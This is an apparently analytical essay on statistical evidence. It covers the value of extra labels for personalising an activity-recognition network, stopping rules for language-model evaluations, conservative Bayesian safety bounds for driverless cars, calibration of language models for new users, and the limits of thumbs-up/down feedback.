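If someone is doing two activities and the network predicts both plus a third, F1 is 0.8. Without labels from the new person, the network's F1 averaged 0.904 and ranged from 0.566 to 0.986 across individuals.

### Nine intercepts and 64,000 particles

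Olayinka put a hierarchical model on top of the network. For person p, window i and activity k, it sets

log-odds = α_k + z_pi · β_k + b_pk

Here z_pi is a list of numbers that the network computes from the window, and α_k and β_k are the same for everyone. The person-specific intercept b_pk raises or lowers the probability that person p is doing activity k, whatever the sensors record. An intercept of 1 raises a 20% probability to 40%. Adding b_pk is like shifting the intercept of a hospital risk score, except that each person has nine intercepts. The model also allows these intercepts to be correlated, so a label for one activity can change the estimates for others.

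A particle filter updates the intercepts after each label. It starts with 16,000 draws of the population values and generates four sets of nine intercepts from each, for a total of 64,000 particles. When a label would push the effective sample size below a quarter of the particle count, the filter applies only part of the label's likelihood, resamples, moves the intercepts with Metropolis steps, and then continues with the rest.

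The filter never moves the population values, so it can run out of distinct ones. Olayinka therefore required at least 400 of the original 16,000 draws to survive and an effective sample size of at least 400. All 47 people's filters passed. The second requirement is almost always met, because the filter already intervenes at an effective sample size of 16,000. Counting the surviving draws is a more useful check, but it can only detect a collapse of the particles. It can't show whether the updated intercepts predict a person's activities any better. The study doesn't test the intercepts as a way of personalising the network, and uses them only as inputs to a second model that predicts how much the person would gain from each of four other methods.

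### Small average gains and some harm

The adapter method trains a small module inserted into the network, and the head method retrains only the network's final layer. A third method does both. The prototype method leaves the network unchanged and adjusts its predictions by comparing the person's windows with typical examples of each activity. In the table, people count as helped if their F1 rose by more than 0.01 and harmed if it fell by more than 0.01.

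| Method | Mean gain, 1 label | Mean gain, 10 labels | Helped, 10 labels | Harmed, 10 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | +0.0010 | +0.0020 | 5 of 47 | 2 of 47 |
| Head | +0.0011 | +0.0004 | 9 of 47 | 5 of 47 |
| Adapter and head | −0.0024 | −0.0045 | 10 of 47 | 12 of 47 |
| Prototype | −0.0024 | −0.0027 | 0 of 47 | 3 of 47 |

The adapter with ten labels gave the largest average gain, 0.002 (bootstrap interval −0.0001 to 0.0039). Training the adapter and head together lowered the average, and with three labels it made predictions worse for 15 people. Joint training adjusts about twice as many parameters as training either one alone, so it can fit both real differences and noise more closely.

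Individual results varied much more than the averages. With ten labels, the adapter raised one person's F1 from 0.854 to 0.870 and lowered another's from 0.791 to 0.764. A developer would want to know in advance which people it would harm, but the second model could not predict this. For all four methods, its Brier score for predicting harm was worse than that of a constant forecast equal to the observed rate of harm (0.269 versus 0.229 for the adapter).

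Lack of data probably explains much of this failure. The second model has 19 inputs, and its data come from only 47 people, fewer than three per input. Olayinka considers the 1,880 recorded gains enough to fit the model, but these are repeated measurements of the same 47 people, each tested with four methods at ten different label counts.

An average can also hide harm to particular groups. In *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025) cite a sleep apnoea classifier that became more accurate overall when it included age and sex, but made more errors for older women and younger men. They also show that when groups are small or there are many personal attributes, it may be impossible to test reliably whether personalisation helps every group. *When Personalization Harms* (2022) gives a constructed example in which personalisation cuts total errors from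 50 to 24 but makes predictions worse for young women.

### What one more label is worth

The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the amount by which new data would improve a decision on average. For the next label, with possible result Y,

EVSI = E_Y[ max_a E(U(a) | data, Y) ] − max_a E(U(a) | data)

where U(a) is the value of action a. In words, take the value of the best action after each possible result, average over the results, and subtract the value of the best action now. The label is worth buying if its EVSI exceeds its cost. As *Expected Value of Sample Information Calculations for Risk Prediction Model Validation* explains, the EVSI is never negative and can't exceed the value of knowing the truth.

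Suppose a developer can keep the general network, with a value of 0, or personalise it. Personalising is equally likely to raise or lower a person's F1 by 0.02, and the developer subtracts a further 0.01 if F1 falls. The expected value of personalising is 0.5 × 0.02 − 0.5 × 0.03 = −0.005, so without more data the developer keeps the general network.

Suppose a label gives a favourable or unfavourable sign that is right 80% of the time. After a favourable sign, personalising is worth 0.8 × 0.02 − 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.010. After an unfavourable sign, the developer keeps the general network. The two signs are equally likely, so the EVSI is 0.5 × 0.010 = 0.005.

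If the sign is right only 58% of the time, the expected value of personalising is −0.001 even after a favourable sign. The developer would make the same choice whatever the label showed, so the EVSI is zero. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, traces this observation to a 1984 paper by Radner and Stiglitz. Whitmeyer argues that the effect disappears under a different measure of information, but a developer has to obtain information in whole labels.

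### Why the rule led to no purchases

Olayinka measured every deduction in units of F1. In the primary setting, the deduction was 0.001 for each label and 0.0005 for the computation needed to personalise, and any drop in F1 carried a penalty of 0.01. The EVSI was zero at every step for all 47 people, so the rule called for no labels and kept the general network.

The adapter's results show how much these costs matter. Giving everyone an adapter trained on ten labels had an average value of

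0.0020 − 0.0100 − 0.0005 − 0.0028 = −0.0113

The amount subtracted for labels alone was five times the average gain. The last term is the harm penalty, which applied to the 13 people whose F1 fell at all. A person who lost 0.0002 incurred the same penalty as the person who lost 0.0265. Even with nothing subtracted for labels, the total would have been −0.0013.

Whether 0.001 is a reasonable F1 penalty per label depends on how long people use the device. They provide the labels once but benefit for as long as they wear it, so the penalty should be smaller in a year-long study than in a one-week study.

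The EVSI was exactly zero because of another restriction on personalisation, not because of the costs. The study allowed personalisation only if the gain had at least a 90% chance of exceeding a minimum, set at 0.01 in the primary setting, and at most a 10% chance of being negative. In the two-action example, a favourable sign from the better label raises the chance of a benefit to only 80%, so personalisation would remain forbidden and a label otherwise worth 0.005 would have an EVSI of zero. In the real data, the adapter with ten labels produced a gain above 0.01 for about one person in nine. Personalisation would have been allowed only if the second model could identify such a person with 90% confidence, and it was far from accurate enough.

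Olayinka repeated the analysis with 216 combinations of three minimum gains, six label prices, three computation costs and four harm penalties. The rule never called for buying a label at any price when the minimum gain was 0.005 or 0.01, but it called for buying labels for one person when there was no minimum. Because the minimum gain affects the decision only through the 90% requirement, this difference supports the view that the requirement made the EVSI zero.

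The rule had the highest average value of the policies compared in 199 of the 216 settings. Giving everyone an adapter did better in 14 of the 36 settings with free labels and in 3 of the 36 where a label cost 0.0005. The rule did best in every setting where a label cost 0.001 or more. These made up two thirds of the total, so the figure of 199 depends heavily on which settings were chosen. The 90% and 10% limits were the same in every setting.

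### Whether a better rule or better labels would have helped

The one-step rule compares the cost of one label with the value of that label alone, so it can miss labels that are useful only together. In *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (2013), Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton explain that analysts use this shortcut because evaluating every possible sequence of observations is intractable. In the two-action example, one label that is right 58% of the time is worth nothing, but ten independent ones are together worth 0.0028. At a cost of 0.0002 per label, all ten would be worth collecting, but the rule would never collect the first. *Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization* (2009) gives a similar example, in which a one-step rule stops before the first measurement although several in a row would be worth their cost.

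The shortcut also makes the rule reject free labels, because it buys only when the EVSI is greater than the price, and here both are zero. But looking further ahead could not have made the adapter worthwhile at the primary price. The published scores show that a developer who knew exactly whom a ten-label adapter would help, and used it only for them, would have raised average F1 by just 0.0035, which is less than the 0.010 price of ten labels per person.

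The small gains are harder to explain. Olayinka cites an earlier study of the same 47 people, in which Chandrasekaran and colleagues used six-example adapters to raise average F1 by 4.6 percentage points, from 88.0% to 92.6%. F1 improved for 41 people and fell slightly for the other six, who already had high scores. The new study's adapter gained only 0.1 percentage points with six labels.

Olayinka suggests that the newer general model, at 90.4%, left less room for improvement. That could account for about half of the earlier gain, but the 2.2 points between 90.4% and 92.6% would remain unexplained. If lack of room were the main reason, people with low starting scores should have gained more, but the correlation between starting F1 and the ten-label adapter gain was only −0.06. The cause remains uncertain because the two studies differed in training, windowing and evaluation, and Olayinka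 did not rerun the earlier method.

The choice of labels is a plausible explanation. Olayinka always took a person's windows in chronological order, and a new window starts every 5 seconds. If the ten labelled windows are consecutive, they cover only 105 seconds and probably include few of the nine activities. The gaps between labelled and later windows suggest that they are consecutive, because each gap is 12 windows long, just enough to prevent overlap at the 5-second spacing.

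Labels that cover every activity can be far more useful. *BayaHAR* (Burzer, Beigl, Riedel and colleagues, 2026) adapted networks to new wearers using one labelled 3-second window per activity. Across four datasets with 6 to 18 activities each, F1 averaged over activities rose by 2.8 to 33.4 percentage points.

The method represents each activity by a prototype, which is the average of the network's internal descriptions of that activity's windows. It then averages the general prototype with the new person's, using weights. With one example, the two get equal weight, so the prior counts as much as one observation. This is probably too little, because the prior variance includes variation between windows of the same person as well as differences between people. Even so, on the dataset with the smallest gain, the weighted average raised F1 by 2.8 points, while using the new person's examples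 alone lowered it by 2.7.

These results don't show that the 47 people in Olayinka's study would have gained as much. A rise of 33 points is possible only if the general model starts below 67%. Burzer and colleagues also drew their labelled windows at random from the recordings they used for testing, so the sensors were probably in the same position for both. In Olayinka's study the test windows came later, which is closer to real use. A fairer way to test whether labels are worth collecting would be to get one example of every activity from each new wearer and then measure accuracy on another day.

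### Stopping rules for language-model evaluations

Evaluators of language models also have to decide when more data is worth collecting. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes adding samples until credible intervals reach widths chosen in advance. The software in *Knowing When to Stop*, from UK AISI, applies the same idea to single questions and to groups of questions, such as one model's results on one benchmark. By default, it stops testing when the 97% credible interval is narrower than a chosen width (5 percentage points in the paper's experiments). It can also stop when the interval is barely shrinking.

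In nine settings with about 2,000 planned trials each, these rules would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials. Scores from the shortened runs differed from those of the full runs by 0.6 percentage points on average and 2.2 at most. Right-or-wrong scoring saved 59% to 84%, and continuous scores saved at least 93% because each one carries more information. These savings depend on the planned length, so an evaluator who had planned 500 trials would save a much smaller percentage.

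When the estimated success rate is below 1%, the software multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the 5-point limit. Without this safeguard, and assuming a uniform prior and independent trials, testing would stop after 68 trials if the model had never succeeded. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 50% chance of showing no success in 68 trials. With the safeguard, testing would stop after about 350 trials, and that chance would fall to 3%. None of the nine settings had a score low enough to trigger the safeguard, but the paper tests it separately.

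The intervals can also be too narrow. In simulations of right-or-wrong scoring, nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. The intervals also describe the average over the questions asked, not new ones. Suppose a model scores 50% on 198 questions and differences between questions account for 74% of the variance, as in the programming example. Even if the evaluator knew the model's exact success rate on those questions, a 97% interval for its average over all similar questions would be about 13 points wide.

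Stopping at a fixed interval width can also mean testing too little or too much for the decision at hand. If a company will deploy a system only when its failure rate is below 10%, an interval from 8% to 12% is narrow enough to stop testing but leaves the decision open. An interval from 1% to 7% would require more trials, although it is already fairly clear that the system meets the threshold. An EVSI rule would tend to continue testing in the first case and stop in the second, but the company would first have to put a value on deploying a system that fails too often and on rejecting one that doesn't.

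## Using a driverless car's safety record in new operating conditions

A driverless car has to fail so rarely that its record in a new city or season usually contains no failures, whereas a company that accepts any failure rate below 10% will usually see some during testing. A record without failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate but gives little idea of how far below that limit the rate is, so the conclusion depends heavily on the prior.

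### What a run without failures shows

Suppose a car has the same probability p of failing in every trial and the trials are independent. A trial can be a trip, a mile or a traffic scenario. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln(0.05), which is 2.996. After 200 failure-free scenarios, the bound is about 1.5%. Lowering the bound to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 failure-free scenarios, and lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

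Targets for deaths are far stricter. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses the 2013 rate for human drivers in the United States, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, from a RAND Corporation study. A driverless car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. If the target were 100 times stricter, it would have to drive 27.5 billion miles without a death.

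A car whose true failure rate is only just within the limit will probably fail such a test. If its rate is half the limit, it has a 22% chance of completing the required run without a failure, and if its rate is a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%.

The 95% means that if the rate were above the bound, a clean record this long would occur at most 5% of the time. It isn't the probability that the rate is below the bound. To calculate that probability, an assessor needs a prior. A uniform prior over all rates gives almost the same bound, but it implies that before testing, the assessor expected the car to fail in half of its trials.

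### Choosing the worst prior that fits

An assessor who has studied the car's design and simulations may be able to defend a single statement, such as an 80% chance that the failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000 per scenario. Many priors are consistent with this statement. One of them, Beta(1, 16,094), also implies a chance of about 1 in 10 million that the failure probability is above 1 in 1,000. Nobody has defended that second claim, yet anyone who used this prior would conclude that the car needs no testing.

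Conservative Bayesian inference avoids such accidental claims. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, considers every prior that fits, and reports the lowest confidence that any of them gives. Let c be the assessor's confidence that the failure probability is at most ε, and suppose the assessor wants to claim that it is at most p, a looser limit. For a failure-free record, Zhao and colleagues prove that the worst prior has just two possible values:

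- With probability c, the failure probability is exactly ε. This is the worst car that still meets the design goal, so a clean record is as unlikely as it can be for a good car.
- With probability 1 − c, it is just above p. This car barely misses the limit, so a clean record is as likely as it can be for an unacceptable car.

Bayes' rule then gives the guaranteed confidence after n failure-free scenarios:

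c(1 − ε)^n / [c(1 − ε)^n + (1 − c)(1 − p)^n]

With c = 80%, ε = 1 in 10,000 and p = 1 in 1,000, the good car has a 98.0% chance of completing 200 scenarios without a failure, and the unacceptable one has an 81.9% chance. The guaranteed confidence is

0.8 × 0.980 / (0.8 × 0.980 + 0.2 × 0.819) = 82.7%

The 200 scenarios have added less than three percentage points, because both cars would probably have passed. The number needed for 95% confidence depends strongly on c:

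| Prior confidence in 1 in 10,000 | Failure-free scenarios needed for 95% confidence in 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |

The 3/n rule requires about 3,000, so the conservative method can require either more or less evidence than the rule. The same is true for deaths. Zhao and colleagues find that if an assessor is 90% confident that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles without a death are enough to claim that it is at least as safe as human drivers. If the assessor is only 10% confident, the same claim takes 476 million miles.

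The assessor's main task is therefore to justify c. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting from the share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that later proved safe. They also suggest relying on simple backup systems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can check these more thoroughly than a neural network. Even with a well-supported c, the method never supports a claim stricter than ε, however far the car drives, because the assessor has given no reason to believe in one.

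Which prior is worst also depends on the question. After the 200 clean scenarios, the two-value prior above gives an expected failure rate of 2.6 per 10,000. The prior that gives the highest expected rate puts the unacceptable car at about 55 failures per 10,000, and the expected rate is then 5.2 per 10,000. A prior that is conservative for one question can therefore be optimistic by a factor of two for another.

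The conservative method becomes much stricter after a failure. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, one death has occurred and the claim is at most 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles. Supporting it takes 1.15 billion miles in total with a uniform prior and 3.9 billion with the conservative method, even with 90% prior confidence. Under the worst prior, good cars are now almost perfect, with one death per 10^15 miles, so a single death is strong evidence that the car is not a good one. The assumed floor of 10^-15, which hardly mattered before the death, now largely determines the required mileage.

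### Counting scenarios from the old conditions

A car that has driven safely through the winter has a record that should say something about the summer. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, note that assessors usually either count such a record in full or discard it. They propose a conservative method that gives it partial credit. The car stays the same and only the conditions change, from autumn and winter to spring and summer in one city. The assessor states three beliefs:

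- The failure probability in the old conditions is at most 1 in 10,000, with 80% confidence.
- The failure probability in the new conditions is at most 1 in 10,000, also with 80% confidence.
- The failure probability in the new conditions is no higher than in the old ones, with 90% confidence.

The claim is again that the failure probability in the new conditions is at most 1 in 1,000. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report that with 200 failure-free scenarios in the new conditions, the guaranteed confidence in this claim rises from 84.4% with no scenarios from the old conditions to about 89.9% with 1,000. They conclude that 1,000 old scenarios can replace about 120 new ones. They omit the proof and refer to similar proofs elsewhere.

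The 84.4% is too high. With no old scenarios, only the new ones count, and the single-context formula gives 82.7%. The added belief about the two seasons can't raise this figure, as the following prior shows. It satisfies all three beliefs:

| Probability | Failure probability, old conditions | Failure probability, new conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | Certain to fail | 1 in 10,000 |
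| 10% | Never fails | Just above 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | Just above 1 in 1,000 | Just above 1 in 1,000 |

With 200 new scenarios and no old ones, this prior gives exactly 82.7%. Adding 1,000 old ones raises this to 84.7%, so 89.9% is not a lower bound either. The assessor's stated beliefs allow this prior, so no valid guarantee can exceed the figures below. The last column shows how many new scenarios would have had the same effect as the old record.

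| Old failure-free scenarios | Confidence after 200 new ones | Equivalent in new scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.7% | 0 |
| 100 | 81.3% | −105 |
| 1,000 | 84.7% | 163 |
| 10,000 | 75.5% | −489 |

The published exchange rate of 120 doesn't follow from the published confidences. By the single-context formula, going from 84.4% to 89.9% takes about 550 more new scenarios, not 120. The published rate could still be right, since it is below the 163 in the table. Without the proof, readers can't tell whether the paper contains a calculation error or an unstated assumption.

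The values are negative because a few old successes rule out a car that always fails in the old conditions but is safe in the new ones, which removes some of the probability that supported the claim. Such a car is unrealistic, but replacing it with one that fails 1% of the time in the old conditions would give almost the same result after 1,000 scenarios. A record of 10,000 old successes is strong evidence that the car never fails in the old conditions, and under this prior such a car is unsafe in the new ones.

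This fall in confidence would not happen if the assessor could also defend the claim that the new conditions, if worse, multiply the failure probability by little more than ten. A car whose failure probability is just above the limit in the new conditions would then have had a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000 in the old ones, and 10,000 old successes would be no more likely for this car than for a good one. The guaranteed confidence after 200 new scenarios would be about 89% instead of 75.5%.

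### When a longer record means more testing

Zhao and colleagues had already found the same effect in 2020, when they introduced conservative priors for two contexts. Their assessor is 90% confident that a car meets its design goal in city A, but has no separate belief about the goal in city B, only some confidence that B is no worse than A. The car has driven 69 million miles in A without a death, enough to claim there that it is at least as safe as human drivers. To make the same claim in B with 95% confidence, it needs:

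| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further miles in B without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

With 80% confidence, the car needs more miles in B than it needed in A, despite its record in A. The comparison is a little unfair because the 69 million miles in A relied on 90% confidence in the design goal, while the two beliefs together guarantee only 70% for B. An assessor who started with 70% confidence and no record from A would need 194 million miles, so the record reduces the requirement by only about 20 million miles.

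If the car drives much further in A, the number of miles needed in B eventually rises without limit. Zhao and colleagues call this a "too good to be true" case. An assessor who gets this result should probably look for another belief to add, as in the example with a factor of ten, before doing more testing.

The same calculation applies to a software update, with the old version as A and the new one as B. Zhao and colleagues warn against relying on a trend of improvement, because an update can make a car less safe even if most earlier updates made it safer.

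### When the record lacks detail

These methods use the operating record as given. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied records that include the number of failures but not their type. In their example, a monitor either allows the car's planned move or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly (a false alarm) or by allowing a dangerous move (a missed danger). They assume that every label in the record is correct.

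Not recording which kind of failure occurred makes no difference if there have been no failures, but it can make a very large difference after one. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the monitor's total failure probability is at most 1.09 × 10^-10 and assumes that neither kind of failure has a probability below 10^-15. The monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then has one failure. Restoring 95% confidence in the original claim takes roughly 9 billion further correct decisions if the record doesn't show which kind of failure it was, and about 10 trillion if it does.

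Knowing the kind of error leads to a stricter result because the worst prior can now be chosen to match it. If the error was a false alarm, the worst prior is one in which good monitors almost never give false alarms and nearly all their errors are missed dangers. Without the assumed minimum for each kind of failure, the prior could assume that good monitors never give false alarms. A single false alarm would then reduce the guaranteed confidence to zero, and no later record could restore it.

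Salako and Muhammad show that an assessor with an incomplete record can still get a valid bound by calculating the confidence for every possible split between the two kinds of failure and reporting the lowest. This would be more cautious than treating all failures alike, but the result may be too low to be useful.

Even complete labels can be uncertain. If the monitor brakes and there is no crash, the record doesn't show whether there would have been one without braking. Engineers have to simulate what would have happened, and the study doesn't model errors in those simulations.

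Salako and Muhammad also relaxed the assumption that decisions are independent. If there is some doubt about independence, the guaranteed confidence rises at first as the failure-free record grows, then falls towards zero. A very long run without failures may mean only that the car stayed in easy conditions, where one success makes the next more likely. The 3/n rule doesn't account for this, so 3,000 scenarios from a few quiet streets are much weaker evidence than the rule implies.

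### HIP-LLM: usage mixes and sets of priors for language models

Language models fail often enough that evaluators rarely have to work from a record with no failures. Finding out what users will ask is harder. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, whose ranges of beta priors appeared in the first section, call their method for language models HIP-LLM, for hierarchical imprecise probability. It has three levels: subdomains (such as basic Python exercises), domains (such as coding) and the whole model. Subdomains in the same domain share a beta prior with mean m and prior strength k. A domain's success rate is the average of its subdomains' rates, weighted by use, and the model's success rate is the average of its domains' rates, weighted the same way.

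The prior for m is a beta distribution with parameters a and b, and the prior for k is a gamma distribution with parameters c and d. The assessor gives a range for each of these four parameters instead of an exact value, and the software samples 160 combinations per domain. For any threshold, such as a success rate of 80%, the software reports the lowest and highest posterior probabilities that the true rate is below that threshold. Plotting these for all thresholds gives a band, which the paper calls an envelope.

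An assessor can easily choose ranges for a and b that don't match their belief. The paper gives the example of an assessor who expects a success rate between 80% and 90%, and suggests a from 8 to 18 and b from 2 to 4. But a = 8 and b = 4 are both within these ranges and give an expected rate of 67%, so the resulting band would include a much more pessimistic view than the assessor stated.

The envelope is also less conservative than the bounds for cars. HIP-LLM includes only beta and gamma priors within the chosen ranges, so a prior of a different shape could give a result outside the envelope. This limitation matters less with hundreds of graded answers than with a record that contains no failures.

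### What the usage mix changes

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried the method on four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used two datasets for coding and two for reading comprehension, which they call reasoning. They had no data on real use, so they weighted the datasets by size, which gave coding 15% of the total weight and reasoning 85%.

Sonnet 4.5 answered about 48% of the coding tasks and 87% of the reasoning tasks correctly, after weighting within each domain. With the paper's mix, its overall success rate is

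0.149 × 48% + 0.851 × 87% = 81%

For a programmer who uses it for coding 90% of the time, the success rate is 52%. The chance of ten successes in a row falls from about 12% to less than 0.2%.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also varied the mix of datasets within the reasoning domain. When the share of the harder dataset, taken from school reading exams, rose from 10% to 90%, the success rate implied by the models' scores fell from 89% to 85% for Sonnet 4.5 and from 87% to 59% for GPT-4o. They take this as evidence that GPT-4o is much more sensitive to the mix. But this depends on GPT-4o's score of 55% on the school exams, which conflicts with other results in the paper that rank it second on that dataset and second overall. If the score is a mistake, as it may be, most of the difference between the two models would disappear.

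A simulation compared HIP-LLM with simpler methods, using known success rates (58.6% overall) and 100 to 1,000 observations per subdomain. A beta-binomial model with uniform priors was off by 1.3 percentage points when it weighted subdomains by dataset size and by 0.8 when it used the true mix of subdomains. With the true mix, HIP-LLM was off by 0.4 to 1.2 points, depending on the prior. HIP-LLM showed how much the choice of prior mattered but was not clearly more accurate.

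In the larger simulation, with ten times as much data, the plain model did slightly worse when given the true mix than when given the dataset sizes, which suggests that chance influenced these comparisons. Two of HIP-LLM's ranges for the median also lie entirely outside the 90% intervals reported for the same estimates. Each median must lie inside its interval, so at least some of these figures are wrong, and the larger simulation can't show which method is best.

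The experiments used only two subdomains per domain, which is too few to learn how much subdomains differ, so the prior for k largely determines how far HIP-LLM pools them. An assessor with ten or twenty subdomains would benefit much more from the method's hierarchical part.

### Who can justify the belief that new conditions are no worse?

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues' study of seasons supports its 90% belief with the share of driving that takes place in adverse scenarios, which is 14% in the old conditions and 9% in the new ones. These shares are relevant evidence, but the paper doesn't calculate the 90% from them.

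Suppose the car fails in 1 of every 1,000 adverse scenarios and 1 of every 50,000 ordinary ones. Reweighting for the summer mix of scenarios lowers its predicted failure rate from 1.6 per 10,000 in winter to 1.1. But summer may bring more cyclists and low sun, which are classed as ordinary. If the car fails in 1 of every 12,500 ordinary summer scenarios, its overall failure rate is slightly above the winter rate. The first 1,000 summer scenarios would probably not reveal the change, since a car with this failure rate has an 85% chance of completing them without a failure.

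A developer could instead look at earlier moves to new cities or seasons. If the car had been no less safe after each of eight earlier moves, a uniform prior would give a 90% chance that the same will be true of the next one. Reaching 99%, the level at which Zhao and colleagues' car needs only 19 million more miles, would take 98 such moves. The developer would also need to know that each move was harmless, which is difficult when serious failures are so rare.

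Events more frequent than crashes could help, but only if their rate reflects how safe the car is. Zhao and colleagues advise against using the rate at which human safety drivers take over from the car for this. Drivers sometimes intervene unnecessarily or miss real dangers, and they may pay less attention as the car improves. A fall in takeovers could mean that the car is safer or that its drivers trust it too much. Near misses identified independently of the driver would be better evidence, though someone would still have to show that they predict crashes.

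A conservative bound is reasonable for a regulator deciding whether to allow cars without safety drivers, because a mistaken approval could kill people. It would be a poor choice for an operator forecasting repair costs, since the worst prior that fits is rarely the most plausible one. A hierarchical model of earlier cities would give the operator a better forecast, if there are enough cities and enough recorded failures to fit it.

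If 1,000 old scenarios are worth at most 163 new ones, and new ones are cheap to collect, the developer should collect them. If the target requires millions of miles, a staged rollout is more practical, and Salako and Muhammad suggest applying conservative bounds as part of one. A small fleet starts in the new conditions, and the developer adds cars only as the local record supports it. If the new conditions turn out to be worse than the old ones, fewer people will have been exposed to the danger.

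## Learning about new users when correct answers are missing

Operators of chat services seldom learn which answers were wrong, but they see a new user's questions immediately. Some users also click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and a second language model can grade the answers for a few cents. Any of these can improve a prediction for a new user, but only with an assumption about how it relates to the correct answers, and operators usually can't test that assumption with the user's own data.

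### Inferring the kind of user from 20 questions

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, the probability it assigns to the option it picks serves as its confidence. Suppose that at 80% confidence a model is right 90% of the time in history and 60% of the time in mathematics. If two thirds of its answers at that confidence are about history and the rest are about mathematics, 80% of them are right overall and the model looks calibrated. But a new user who asks about mathematics nine times out of ten, and history otherwise, should expect only 63% of the answers given at 80% confidence to be right.

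Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024), in *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, trained a second model to make this correction from the questions alone. Their recalibrator reads a few questions from a new group and outputs a precision curve, which gives, for each confidence threshold, the share of answers above it that are right. The training works like this:

1. Take questions with known answers, sorted into domains such as virology or abstract algebra, and record the first model's answers and confidence.
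2. Create an artificial group by mixing randomly chosen domains in random proportions, such as 80% biology and 20% history.
3. Use the known answers to compute the group's true precision at ten thresholds.
4. Show the recalibrator 20 of the group's questions without their answers, and train it to predict those ten values.

Mixing domains produces far more training groups than there are domains. Li and colleagues made 20,000 groups for training and 2,000 new ones for testing.

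Training penalises an overestimate five times as heavily as an equally large underestimate. If a group's true precision is equally likely to be 80% or 90%, the best prediction under this rule is 81.7%, below the average of 85%. This downward bias is useful for deciding which answers to trust, but less suitable for forecasting a success rate. When the goal was to find a threshold above which 90% of answers are right, the recalibrator succeeded for 85% of groups, compared with 68% when training penalised both kinds of error equally.

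To correct an individual confidence figure, the method works out the accuracy within a narrow band of the curve. Suppose a group has 60 answers above 70% confidence, of which the recalibrator predicts 85% are right, and 40 above 80% confidence, of which it predicts 90% are right. That makes 51 and 36 correct answers, so 15 of the 20 answers in between would be right, or 75%. The subtraction magnifies errors in the predictions. If the recalibrator had predicted 87% instead of 85% at the lower threshold, the band's accuracy would have come out as 81%.

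The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between confidence and accuracy for two language models from 2023. MMLU is a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and XNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another. Temperature scaling makes all of a model's confidence figures more or less extreme by the same factor.

| Correction | PaLM 2 on MMLU | LLaMA-65B on MMLU | PaLM 2 on XNLI |
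|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 10.9 | 5.9 |
| Temperature from all training domains | 6.3 | 9.9 | 5.7 |
| Temperature from the group's 20 questions, with answers | 7.9 | 12.0 | 9.4 |
| Recalibrator, without answers | 5.3 | 7.4 | 4.5 |
| The group's true curve | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

The recalibrator did best in all three tests, but it closed only a fifth to two fifths of the distance between no correction and the true curve. For PaLM 2 on MMLU, it made calibration worse in 38% of the test groups. Twenty correct answers were too few to fit even a single temperature. They might be useful for updating the recalibrator's curve as a prior, but the comparison did not include this.

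The curve comes from results on similar questions, as do the priors that RAP retrieves for a new prompt. The recalibrator therefore relies on the model being right as often, at a given confidence, on the new group's questions as on similar questions in training. It can adjust for a new usage mix but not for a change in behaviour. For example, two customers in different countries who ask the same tax questions without naming the country would get the same curve, even if the model's answers are correct for only one country.

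Most of the tests were weak checks of this assumption because the test groups were new mixtures of familiar domains. Li and colleagues also held out ten of the 150 XNLI domains. On groups made from these, the recalibrator found a threshold with 90% precision in 74% of cases, compared with 63% for a single average curve. But each XNLI domain is one genre in one of 15 languages, so every held-out genre still appeared in training in at least five other languages. A customer with an entirely new subject would be a harder test. The 20 questions were also drawn at random from the group, while a real user's first 20 may all concern the same problem.

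The method needs questions with one correct answer, and Li and colleagues leave open-ended answers to future work. Most of a chat service's answers are open-ended, so the service needs other signs that an answer was good.

### Why thumbs-up and thumbs-down can't settle quality

Let q be the share of good answers. Suppose satisfied users respond with probability r₊ and dissatisfied users with probability r₋, and that everyone who responds does so honestly. Then

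thumbs-up per answer = q × r₊

thumbs-down per answer = (1 − q) × r₋

The service observes the two rates on the left, but the right side has three unknowns. Suppose a new customer receives 1,000 answers and clicks thumbs-up on 40 and thumbs-down on 60. Based on the clicks alone, the share of good answers is 40%, but each row of the next table fits the counts exactly.

| Share of good answers | Satisfied users who respond | Dissatisfied users who respond | Ratio of response rates |
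|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 7.5% | 0.4 |
| 40% | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| 60% | 6.7% | 15% | 2.25 |
| 80% | 5% | 30% | 6 |

Every row gives the observed counts the same probability, so Bayes' rule leaves the rows' relative weights unchanged from the prior. Ten times as many clicks at the same rates would not help distinguish the rows. The only firm limit is that the share of good answers must be between 4% and 94%, because response rates can't exceed 100%.

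If the ratio of response rates, κ = r₋/r₊, were known, quality would follow from

q = κ / (κ + thumbs-down/thumbs-up)

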